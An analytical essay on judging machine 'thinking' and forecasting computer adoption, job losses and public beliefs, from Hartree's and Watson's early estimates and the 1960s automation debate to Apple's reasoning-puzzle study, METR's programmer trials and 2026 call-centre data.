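People can always defend the claim that machines don't think by changing what counts as thinking. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, observes that when phones began to beat grandmasters, people agreed that chess doesn't need intelligence rather than call computers intellectually superior. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a computer will be able to do next year.

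### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small increments. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

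To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, but the method stays the same.

The Apple team found that ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, neither kind got anything right. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

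In its headline on Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking", the Guardian reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in the face of complex problems. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, asked whether the paper was a knockout blow. "The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledged that puzzles represent only a narrow slice of reasoning.

Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a reply within days, with an AI model as co-author. He later said it had begun partly as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points were serious. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have solved them. The longest Tower of Hanoi answers also exceeded the models' output limit of about 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one.

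The table assumes ten tokens per move. Its last column shows the chance of an error-free answer if a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

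The output limit explains failures from about 13 disks upward, but the models were already failing at eight to ten. A very small rate of slips would produce much of that earlier decline, and would look like a collapse on a graph, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had mixed results. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when they could answer in stages, so the output limit was not the whole problem. But they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the test included only solvable puzzles.

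The Apple team had therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which were unreliable at carrying out a long routine by hand. Headlines presented this as a limit on solving complex problems in general. About six weeks later, experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions are only a page or two long but hard to find.

### Proofs nobody dictated

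The results of 2026 are much stronger evidence against that broader conclusion. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy help from AI, that this can happen without an outside force. The same month, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

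Computers have checked both fluid-flow proofs. This matters for the Apple debate because a long proof, like a long list of moves, fails if one step is wrong. A checking program can reject a faulty step and have the model try again, but the models Apple tested had to write out their moves without such help. A system can therefore do long tasks reliably even if its model sometimes makes mistakes. Few people need a model to list 1,023 moves correctly on its own, and the proofs don't show whether one now could.

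David Harvey, an expert on multiplication algorithms, explained in October that most mathematicians had thought it impossible to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. OpenAI had by then published an AI-generated method that needs very slightly fewer. The belief was reasonable, since decades of work had not beaten that bound, but nobody had proved it.

People still chose these problems. In the Navier–Stokes case, Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Samuel could cite such facts to argue, correctly, that the purposes were human. But the agents had no finished proof to copy, and they could find the steps without anyone at OpenAI knowing them in advance.

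## From what a machine can do to how many will be used and whose jobs will go

Knowing what a machine can do is not enough to predict how many organisations will use one or how many people will lose their jobs as a result. Adoption also depends on price, competing products and whether managers can find a use for the machine. Employment depends on all of these factors, and on how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper. Forecasters and reporters from the 1940s to the 1960s often predicted adoption or job losses from the machines' abilities alone, and they tended to expect far too few computers and far too much unemployment.

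### A handful of machines

In 1946 the mathematician Max Newman asked the Royal Society for money to build a computer at Manchester. Sir Charles Darwin, whose laboratory was planning its own computer, the ACE, advised against it because he thought the ACE alone would meet the country's needs. Hartree supported the request, and the Society granted it.

A few years later Hartree reportedly thought that three computers would be enough. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008), a message to a mailing list, reproduces the story from a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden. Bowden had joined the electronics firm Ferranti in 1950 and asked Hartree for his opinion. Hartree told him that the machines then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. In another version, dated 1950, Hartree supposed there ought to be one in Scotland as well.

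Bowden heard the remark himself, but he recalled it almost twenty years later, and the Cambridge machine had in fact been running since 1949. He also said Hartree used to tell the story against himself, so the gist is probably right. A minister gave Parliament unofficial estimates that Britain had 37 computers per million people in 1966, or about 2,000 machines (Hansard, 1967).

Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree* quotes Hartree's 1946 remark that the implications of the ACE were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". The next year he invited the catering company J. Lyons to Cambridge, and the meeting led to LEO, the first computer to do routine office work. He therefore helped create demand for office computing, which his own estimate had left out.

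People also quote Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, as saying that the whole world would need perhaps a dozen computers, or six, or even two or three. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, traced these versions to Aiken's remark that one or two machines would suffice for one special kind of use. The quoted versions leave out that restriction, which makes a possibly sensible remark sound absurd.

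The most famous estimate has no known source. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for about five computers." The earliest record found for *The Yale Book of Quotations* was in a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions, so the book's editor, Shapiro, used *Our Daily Bleg* to ask readers for help tracing the line. A 1995 biography of Watson published by the IEEE, an engineers' association, calls it "probably apocryphal". The date is also doubtful, because no company had an electronic computer to sell in 1943.

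IBM believes the "world market" line is a garbled version of something Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders in April 1953. He said IBM had taken the plans for the 701 to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and had received 18. If IBM is right, the figure for the "world market" was originally the number of orders expected for one model on one trip. This is only a guess, though, because the two remarks share only the number five.

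### Forecasts that companies did make

IBM's planners did underestimate demand for a different machine, the IBM 650. According to the Computer History Museum, they predicted sales of 50, and the company produced nearly 2,000. The 650 rented for less than $4,000 a month, about a quarter of the 701's price, and customers could use it for business as well as science.

Early estimates of demand weren't always too low. History of Computer Communications describes how two IBM employees persuaded the company to build a general-purpose scientific computer during the Korean War because they thought they could find customers for thirty. IBM made only 19 of that model, the 701, so their estimate was too high, although thirty would have been far too low as an estimate of the whole computer market.

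In a 1961 speech that Martin quotes, Dause Bibby, the president of Remington Rand, said that more than 5,000 computers were in operation and that the company's forecasters expected 10,000 to 15,000 in the United States in five years. Estimates in Hansard give 144 computers per million Americans in 1966, or about 28,000 in total.

| | Computers in the US in 1966 | Average yearly growth from 5,000 in 1961 |
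|---|---|---|
| Remington Rand's lower forecast | 10,000 | 15% |
| Remington Rand's higher forecast | 15,000 | 25% |
| Estimate from Hansard's figures | about 28,000 | 41% |

The figure of 28,000 is rough, because people disagreed about which machines counted as computers. But it fits with the 1967 count in History of Information's *35,000 Computers Are Operational in the United States*. TIME's *Computers* reported that the industry had shipped 13,700 machines in its best year, apparently 1966. That is almost the maximum number that Bibby's forecasters had expected to be in use in the whole country.

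The growth was visible soon after he spoke. The federal government had 524 computers in 1960 and an estimated 1,006 in June 1962, an increase of nearly 40% a year, according to the U.S. Congress' *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment*. The National Bureau of Standards' *Computers in the Federal Government* shows that the country as a whole had more than 190,000 by 1975, many of them small, cheap machines that did one job.

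Bibby was much less cautious about what a computer could do. In the same speech he repeated a claim that one top American physicist with one of the largest new computers could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers. Someone who overestimates what a machine can do can easily underestimate how many will be sold, particularly if he thinks of it as a rare instrument for physicists.

### Why counting the existing work gave the wrong answer

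The low estimates made sense if computers would only take over calculations that people were already doing. If a country employed 10,000 people with desk calculators, and one computer did the work of 500 of them, which was Berkeley's figure for ENIAC, twenty computers would be enough to do all their work.

This assumes that people will want the same amount of calculation after it becomes much cheaper. A simple way to write the alternative is

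Q = kᵉ

where k is the factor by which the price of a calculation falls, Q is the factor by which the amount of calculation grows, and e measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is 0, Q is 1 and the country still needs twenty computers. If the price falls to a hundredth and e is 1.5, people want 1,000 times as much calculation, and the country needs 20,000 computers of the same speed. Both values are invented, and nobody in 1950 could have known the real value of e. But anyone who estimated demand by counting the existing work had in effect assumed that it was 0.

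Much of the new work was company payrolls, customers' bills and stock records rather than scientific calculation. There was also a great deal of science that nobody had attempted. Hartree had noticed some of this demand. In a 1946 lecture, he said that important economic, medical and sociological problems were waiting for study because they required too much computing.

Bowden told the House of Lords in March 1966 that the latest machines were three thousand times as fast as those of 1952 or 1953 (Hansard, 1966). If the workload had stayed the same, one new computer could have replaced all the early ones in Britain. But he also said the amount of computing needed was almost doubling every year, and the number of machines rose along with their speed.

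Buyers in the early 1950s had given forecasters little reason to expect this. Bowden, who called himself the first man to try to sell commercial computers, remembered offering one to Britain's atomic energy authorities. They replied that they would buy one if his firm could build half a dozen and sell four abroad. American manufacturers sold or leased their computers at steep losses for most of the decade, according to *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* (Mangrum, 2025), and people in the industry didn't know when it would become profitable. A forecaster looking at these losses in 1955 would have been right to be cautious about the next few years, but not about the next twenty.

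### The automation alarm

People who assume the amount of work is fixed make the opposite error about jobs. They reason that if a company needs only so many invoices, and a computer prepares them faster than clerks can, the clerks will have nothing left to do.

Thomas Watson Sr. anticipated this fear. Mangrum recounts that Watson had one of IBM's first machines called a "calculator" because a "computer" had always been a person, and the word might make people think of unemployment. In William Marchant's 1955 Broadway play *The Desk Set*, an engineer arrives at a broadcasting company to install a machine that removes the "pause quotient" from work, his term for walking to the bookshelf or chatting about the weekend. The women in the research department conclude that they will lose their jobs to it.

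In the 1957 film, a computer mistakenly issues dismissal notices to the entire research staff, the head of the network, and the engineer, who isn't on the payroll. The joke depends on the mistake, and the researchers keep their jobs. Audiences could enjoy it whether or not they thought computers threatened office workers.

A congressional subcommittee held hearings on automation in October 1955. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, said unions welcomed the new machinery but the country couldn't rely on displaced workers finding new jobs by themselves. Business witnesses expected automation to create more work than it destroyed. The subcommittee concluded that the best protection was a prosperous economy.

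By then companies had begun to put computers in offices. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed a large computer. Of the 2,800 employees affected, only nine were laid off. The historian Charles Yood, whose research the article describes, thinks the number is a bit misleading. Some companies moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed. If a company didn't replace a woman who left to get married, it had one fewer job to offer applicants, even though it hadn't laid her off.

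Yood also found that by the late 1950s computers had clearly failed to deliver the rapid gains in office productivity that salesmen had promised. Most were doing simple tasks such as payroll. Frightened clerks and hopeful executives had both believed that a computer would soon do most of an office's work, and both were wrong about the timing.

The alarm grew when unemployment stayed above 5% every year from 1958. In 1962 President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation replaced workers. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the group's word for combining computers with self-regulating machinery.

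"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, argued that cybernation would give the economy "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labour. Most people got their income from a job, so as jobs disappeared they would be unable to buy what the machines produced. The memorandum therefore called on the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked. The argument was coherent, but it depended on the claim that machines were already causing the unemployment of the time.

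### The Commission's test

In 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to investigate. Its members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. and the economist Robert Solow. They reasoned that if machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per hour of work should be rising much faster than before.

The Commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, gave these yearly rates for private business:

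| | Before the end of the Second World War | 1947 to 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Including farms | 2% | 3.2% |
| Excluding farms | 2% | 2.5% |

Productivity growth had sped up, but not explosively, and more than half of the acceleration disappeared when the Commission left out farming. Much of the change on farms came from tractors, fertiliser and better seed, and almost none of it came from computers.

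The Commission blamed persistent unemployment mainly on spending that had grown too slowly. To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow by roughly the sum of productivity growth and labour force growth, minus any yearly fall in the hours each person works. If productivity rises by 3.2%, the labour force grows by 1.5% and hours fall by 0.4%, output has to grow by 4.3%. If it grows by only 3.3%, the number of jobs falls behind the number of workers by about 1% a year, even if no unusual machine has been introduced.

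In the Commission's words, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It meant that particular people lost their jobs to technology, while the total number of jobs depended on spending. The Commission still thought displaced workers needed help, and it recommended half a million public service jobs to start with and a minimum income for poor families. *The Triple Revolution* had demanded a similar income for a different reason. Reuther and two other union leaders signed the Commission's report but complained that it lacked urgency.

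By the time the report came out, falling unemployment had largely settled the argument. The rate fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.8% in 1966, while the number of computers grew more than fivefold. By 1969 unemployment was down to 3.5%. The 1964 tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped, which fits the Commission's explanation but also means that the Commission was lucky with its timing. Some people may still have lost their jobs to computers, but the fall in unemployment is hard to reconcile with the claim that computers had already broken the link between jobs and income.

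### Which jobs went

Some occupations did shrink. The number of Americans working in agriculture fell from about 5.5 million in 1960 to 3.5 million in 1970, and coal mining had lost more than half its workers during the 1950s. These losses were enormous for the places concerned, but the causes were harvesting and digging machines and, for coal, competition from oil and gas.

Offices kept hiring despite the fears portrayed in *The Desk Set*. The number of clerical workers rose from about 10 million in 1960 to nearly 14 million in 1970. Computers created a large new clerical occupation, the keypunch operator, who typed data onto cards. That job later disappeared when people began typing directly into the machines. The number of typists and bookkeeping clerks also fell, but mostly from the 1980s, long after the alarm had passed.

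The economist James Bessen went through the 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found only one that automation had since eliminated, the elevator operator. Push-button elevators had existed for decades by 1950, but building owners adopted them widely only after the Second World War, and the operators' jobs disappeared after that. Automation changed many other occupations without eliminating them, and Bessen's count doesn't measure how many jobs those occupations lost.

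In an August 1971 New York Times article that Martin quotes, W. D. Smith wrote that the computer had been less useful than some supporters had supposed and nowhere near as harmful as its detractors claimed. This was a fair verdict on the first 25 years, but it could not settle how computers would affect employment later.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

Today's argument about jobs also depends on how much time AI saves the people who use it, and they can be surprisingly bad at judging this. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

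Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts had predicted even larger reductions.

The trial is strong evidence that people can be wrong about how much time AI saves them, even about whether it saves any. It is much weaker evidence about AI's effect on programming in general, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or later models, but many headlines said only that AI slowed programmers down.

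METR ran another trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. It estimated that programmers who returned from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because the trial had missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

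The 19% slowdown reflects tools from early 2025 and shouldn't be quoted as a fact about current AI, because models have improved enormously since then. The gap between how fast people felt they worked and their measured speed may have lasted longer, and should still worry a company that measures AI's benefits by asking its staff.

### Ninety-five per cent of what?

In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated how many organisations had reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

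| | Looked into it | Ran a pilot | Put it into use successfully | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Tools built for a particular business task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The famous 95% failure rate counts every organisation outside the 5% in the lower row, including the 80% that had never piloted such a tool. Among those that had run a pilot, about a quarter succeeded, as the last column shows. A failure rate of 75% is still poor, but it is much lower than 95%, and general chatbots did very well on the same measure.

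The definition of "success" was also demanding and rather vague, since users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved staff a little time but had no noticeable effect on the accounts would not have counted. The researchers described the figures as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews rather than company records. Project NANDA also had some interest in showing that companies were buying the wrong tools, because it develops technology for connecting AI agents and the report recommended tools of roughly that kind.

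The same report found that employees at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only about 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Counting only official projects would badly underestimate how many people were using AI. Like the payroll computers of the 1950s, the pilots showed that organisations were slow to get measurable savings from a new machine. They provided very little evidence about what the models could do, so readers who took the 95% as evidence that AI didn't work confused adoption with ability.

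### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for job losses, because chatbots can already do much of the work and companies have an obvious reason to use them. In April 2024, K. Krithivasan, chief executive of the outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services, told the Financial Times that AI should ideally leave very little need for call centres, and that chatbots might do much of the work in about a year.

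Two and a half years later, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (October 2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. It ended more than ten years of growth, so it matters more than its modest size suggests. But most of the jobs that Krithivasan expected to become unnecessary still existed.

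The Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, seems to contradict the trend. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported the industry association's figure that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. That figure also covers accounting, medical records and other office work, so call-centre jobs could have grown slowly or even fallen while the total rose. And if companies in rich countries are moving their remaining calls to cheaper countries, Philippine call centres can grow while the number of call-centre jobs worldwide shrinks.

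Moving jobs between countries can't explain a fall in the world total. That makes AI a more plausible cause, but the fall could also be due to customers doing more for themselves on websites and apps. The total also doesn't show what happened to the workers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

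## What the public believed, and whether coverage was the cause

Newspaper clippings show what the press printed about computers, but readers may have believed more or less than they read. The earliest survey that Martin cites in her study of the ENIAC headlines dates from May 1963, seventeen years after the machine's unveiling. Very few people had used a computer by then, so most must have got their ideas about computers in other ways. Newspapers are an obvious possible source, but it is hard to show that they caused those beliefs.

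### Useful tool and thinking machine

Robert S. Lee, a sociologist and IBM consultant, based the 1963 survey on 3,000 personal interviews with a cross-section of the American public. He described the results without percentages in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and discussed them again in an academic journal in 1970.

Most people thought of the computer as a beneficial tool for business, science and the space programme, but Lee found an undercurrent of unease about a machine that thinks for itself. He called the two attitudes "completely independent", meaning that how useful somebody thought computers were didn't predict whether that person found them disturbing. The unease was less about jobs than about feeling less important, because a machine could do something people had thought only a human mind could do.

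Lee also listed some plain mistakes. Many people believed that a computer could solve any problem and always gave the right answer. He thought they had heard, correctly, that computers did arithmetic accurately, and had wrongly assumed the same of the larger problems the arithmetic was used for. Few understood how much work programmers did. Lee admitted that the computer industry's enthusiasm might have contributed to the misconceptions. His admission is notable because IBM, which paid him, had supposedly spent several years telling everyone that computers were morons.

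Holding both attitudes isn't contradictory, because one is about the machine's benefits to society and the other is about what it means for oneself. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a Canadian report by the Social Survey Research Centre on a June 1971 survey of 1,030 people, gives a similar explanation, that people could see how technology benefited society as a whole while fearing what it would do to their own lives and relationships.

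In the Canadian sample, 60% saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine, and 62% agreed that computers make you feel people are just becoming numbers. Those figures add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the sample must have held both views.

### Fourteen per cent or fifty-three?

The Canadian survey is also the best evidence from this period of how many people thought computers could think, because it separately measured several beliefs that writers often treat as one.

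| Belief about computers, Canada, June 1971 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| There is almost no limit to what they can do | 53% |
| They are extremely accurate and exact | 45% |
| They can make some important decisions better than people | 35% |
| The computer is an intelligent machine | 16% |
| They can think the way humans can | 14% |

At least 39% of the sample saw almost no limit to what computers could do but did not say that the machines thought like humans. An article that reported the top row as belief in thinking machines would therefore have been badly wrong. The belief in the top row isn't clearly mistaken, since some people may have meant what computers would eventually do, which was a reasonable forecast in 1971.

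The statements Lee used have the same problem. Martin reprints five of them as signs of the "awesome thinking machine" view. Two were that computers can think like a human being, which was false in 1963, and that there is no limit to what they can do. Someone who understood exactly how a computer worked could have agreed with the other three, which were that computers make you feel machines can be smarter than people, that they are strange and frightening, and that they stagger the imagination.

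The statement that computers were frightening called them "electronic brain machines". Respondents had just heard the newspapers' phrase from the interviewer, so their agreement is poor evidence that they got the idea from a headline.

In 1971, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), a body representing computer professionals, and Time magazine surveyed the American public. A short report in an engineering magazine, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), almost certainly describes this survey. As its title indicates, most Americans viewed computers favourably but had worries in several areas. Lee had found something similar eight years earlier. But this result only shows how people felt about computers, and people can feel positive about a machine they completely misunderstand.

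The Canadian researchers found some evidence of this. When they divided their sample into groups, the people most positive about the benefits of technology tended to be outside regular employment, to have had no experience of computer errors, and to hold an unrealistic view of the computer, either as an intelligent machine or as just another appliance.

Surveys less often asked questions that had a right answer. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society (Understanding of Computers)* (1976) asked whether people or machines cause computer mistakes. About 68% correctly answered that it is usually people, 13% got it wrong and 19% didn't know. The magazine surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany during 1975. About a third of them had some training or experience with computers, a far larger share than in the general population, so the public as a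 whole would probably have done worse.

Many people in the same survey underestimated computers. Creative Computing reported that 80% of the adults, but only 57% of the young people, agreed that computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. That view fitted the payroll machines many of the adults had come across at work, but the young people's answers were closer to what computers would soon be doing.

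### What it would take to blame the headlines

Martin claims that the headlines about ENIAC were a major factor in how the public saw computers for decades. She cites images the press used in 1946 and 1947, and surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still held similar images.

This shows only that public beliefs resembled the coverage. To show that the coverage caused them, someone would have needed to ask people about calculating machines before February 1946, find out which of them then read about ENIAC, and ask them again afterwards. They would also have needed a comparison group who hadn't seen the coverage, because opinions can change for other reasons.

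Suppose that 10% of newspaper readers believed in thinking machines before the announcement and 30% a year later, while among people who saw no coverage the figure rose from 12% to 24%. The estimated effect of the coverage is then

(30 − 10) − (24 − 12) = 8 percentage points

Someone who looked only at the readers would have estimated 20 points, and someone who had only the second survey couldn't have made an estimate. These numbers are made up because nobody collected the real ones. Even in 1973, La Porte and Metlay complained in *They Watch and Wonder* that almost nothing was known about public attitudes to technology in general.

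The long gap between ENIAC's debut and Lee's 1963 interviews makes it even harder to tell whether early coverage shaped what people believed. A 25-year-old whom Lee interviewed had been about eight when ENIAC appeared. The election broadcasts, the perceptron, *Desk Set* and a great deal of advertising all came in between. The later surveys don't form a series either. The 1981 survey was Australian, and its respondents were especially worried about losing jobs and about how much control computers could have over their lives, which is a different complaint from the one Lee heard.

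The belief's persistence could count against Martin's explanation. By 1991 many people had used a personal computer, and few can have remembered a headline from 1946. If they still found computers awesome, the cause may have been something still present then.

Martin herself cites the media researcher Joseph Klapper, who argued that people interpret what they read according to their friends, values and experience, so the press contributes to attitudes but is not their primary cause. She adds that friends and family have since become less influential. That may be true, but it suggests that the press had a stronger effect in the 1990s than in the 1940s.

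She also concludes that the image of the awesome machine may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work, but also that the excitement from the press conference helped computers spread. Both could be true of different people. But if the theory fits both slow and fast adoption, the history of adoption can't test it.

Lee wrote that most people's knowledge of computers was second-hand, mainly from newspaper stories and television events such as election broadcasts. If so, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that most of what people believed about computers, right or wrong, reached them through the media. In Canada in 1971, only 13% reported direct contact with a computer, though the Department of Communications (1971) warned that nobody had told respondents what "direct contact" meant.

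It is unknown whether different wording would have led to different beliefs. Researchers could have begun to test this by giving two groups the same article, headlined "Electronic Brain" for one and "Electronic Computer" for the other, and then asking what the machine could do. This would have measured an effect over minutes, not decades, but Martin cites no evidence even that direct.

I think the press spread the idea of a thinking machine widely and probably made it more vivid. But the Canadian figures suggest its influence was limited, since after 25 years of "brain" headlines only about one person in seven said computers could think as humans do.

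### Other suspects

If Tympas is right that people had called calculating devices brainy for decades, the 1946 headlines about ENIAC mostly repeated a familiar idea. But newspapers had helped make that idea familiar, so this is a better defense of those headlines than of the press as a whole.

Science fiction is another possible cause. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of the genre, includes a 1926 story about a conscious metal brain, twenty years before ENIAC. Martin compares the early photographs, in which small human figures seem to serve a huge machine, with Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*. But fiction could also correct the idea that computers were intelligent. In "Graveyard of Dreams", the people of a distant planet hunt for a great computer left over from a war. A young man they sent to Earth to study computers returns knowing that they want a machine god to take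 over their troubles, and that only the people who build a computer are smart.

Advertisers had a more direct interest in the comparison. Martin cites William Aspray and Donald Beaver, who studied 30 years of computer advertising and concluded that its images and headlines significantly affected what people understood about computers. The same issue of Datamation in which Lee worried about treating computers as people contains many advertisements that did so. One company promised that its optical reader could do almost anything a keypunch operator did, except come back from a weekend "with a three-day hangover". Digital Equipment Corporation described its small computers as "friendly, approachable, creatively adaptable". The readers were professionals who knew better, so these advertisements didn't mislead many people, but they show that the industry found it as useful as reporters did to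 describe computers in human terms.

Finally, even without press coverage, computers may have seemed strange enough to give people the idea that machines could think. Before the 1940s, only people could work through a long problem and choose each next step from the previous result. Someone who saw only the question going in and the answer coming out could easily conclude that thinking had happened in between. Lee's respondents made this sort of inference when they ignored the programmers, and ELIZA's users did so without any headline to prompt them.

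These explanations could all be true, and nobody has the data to show how much each contributed. If I had to rank them, I would put the machine's strangeness first, because it was present in every case, and the newspapers' choice of words lower than Martin does.

### What the science magazines printed

In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore found three patterns in articles they selected from 1,240 in the index of *Scientific American* and about 600 in *New Scientist*.

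Writers borrowed words and ideas from other fields, especially biology and psychology. In 1950 Grey Walter, who built mechanical tortoises, suggested in *Scientific American* that the engineers who designed computers had copied their own brains without realising it. Five years later the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in the same magazine that he saw no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between man and machine.

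Writers also moved quickly from reporting present results to predicting future ones. In 1960 an article in *New Scientist* suggested that AI might help cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a control system. This argument is weak because redefining a disease doesn't provide a way to treat it. In 1964 another contributor was confident that within twenty years a single computer would control road traffic in the busier parts of cities. He was roughly right, as central computers were running the traffic lights in many large cities by 1984.

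The magazines also regularly printed critics. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara to run it and the water of the falls to cool it. His point was fair for vacuum tubes, which engineers soon replaced. Such disputes helped the idea of a thinking machine survive. Natale and Ballatore explain this by comparing AI with parapsychology, where believers and sceptics give each other a reason to continue.

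The comparison is clever, but I doubt it can be tested. If both enthusiasm and criticism feed the myth, only silence could count as evidence against the theory. The study also uses "myth" for any powerful story about a technology, true or false, so the correct forecast about traffic and the bad argument about cancer belong to the same myth. That is a sensible way to study culture, but it means the study's patterns are not a list of errors. The study draws on articles chosen for relevance and gives no counts, so it can't show how common each pattern was or what readers made of it.

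### Mood and knowledge now

In October 2026, AP-NORC, an American polling centre, published a survey titled "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". That finding measures mood and doesn't show what people believe about AI. One person may think so because they believe that chatbots have secret plans, and another because they have read METR's chart correctly. In the same survey, 21% said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. Some of them may well also be worried about AI, just as many of Lee's respondents both admired computers and felt uneasy about them.

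For knowledge, a better question is what a chatbot does when it answers. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked this in 2025. Forty-five per cent thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. A language model actually builds its reply piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training. (Many chatbots can also search the web, so the database answer is less silly than it looks.)

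These two mistakes probably have opposite effects. People who think of a model as a database will expect errors to be as rare as in a good reference book, and may trust a false statement that is worded confidently. If they instead think it follows a script, as ELIZA did, they will be unable to explain how it could write a working program that nobody had written before.

Comparing the public's views with those of experts is useful, but it doesn't quite test the public's knowledge. The Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that 79% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Much of the gap probably comes from AI that people don't notice, such as spam filters and recommendations, and here the experts are likely to be closer to the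 truth. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years (64%, against 39% of the experts). Nobody can check those forecasts yet, and experts in the 1950s were often wrong about the same question.

Content analyses of AI news, such as Cheng and her colleagues' comparison of headlines with research papers, have the same limitation as Martin's because they measure only what people could have read. In 2018 Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied 760 British news articles about AI and found that nearly 60% were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. That was before ChatGPT, and the share may have changed since. Researchers today could easily survey the same people before and after a major announcement and record what they had read, which nobody did in 1946.

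### Has using the machines helped?

Lee had some evidence that familiarity reduced unease. College-educated people without technical training were less uneasy if they had indirect contact with computers through work or friends than those without such contact. He also cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT and found that hardly any were anxious about the machine or thought of it as a person.

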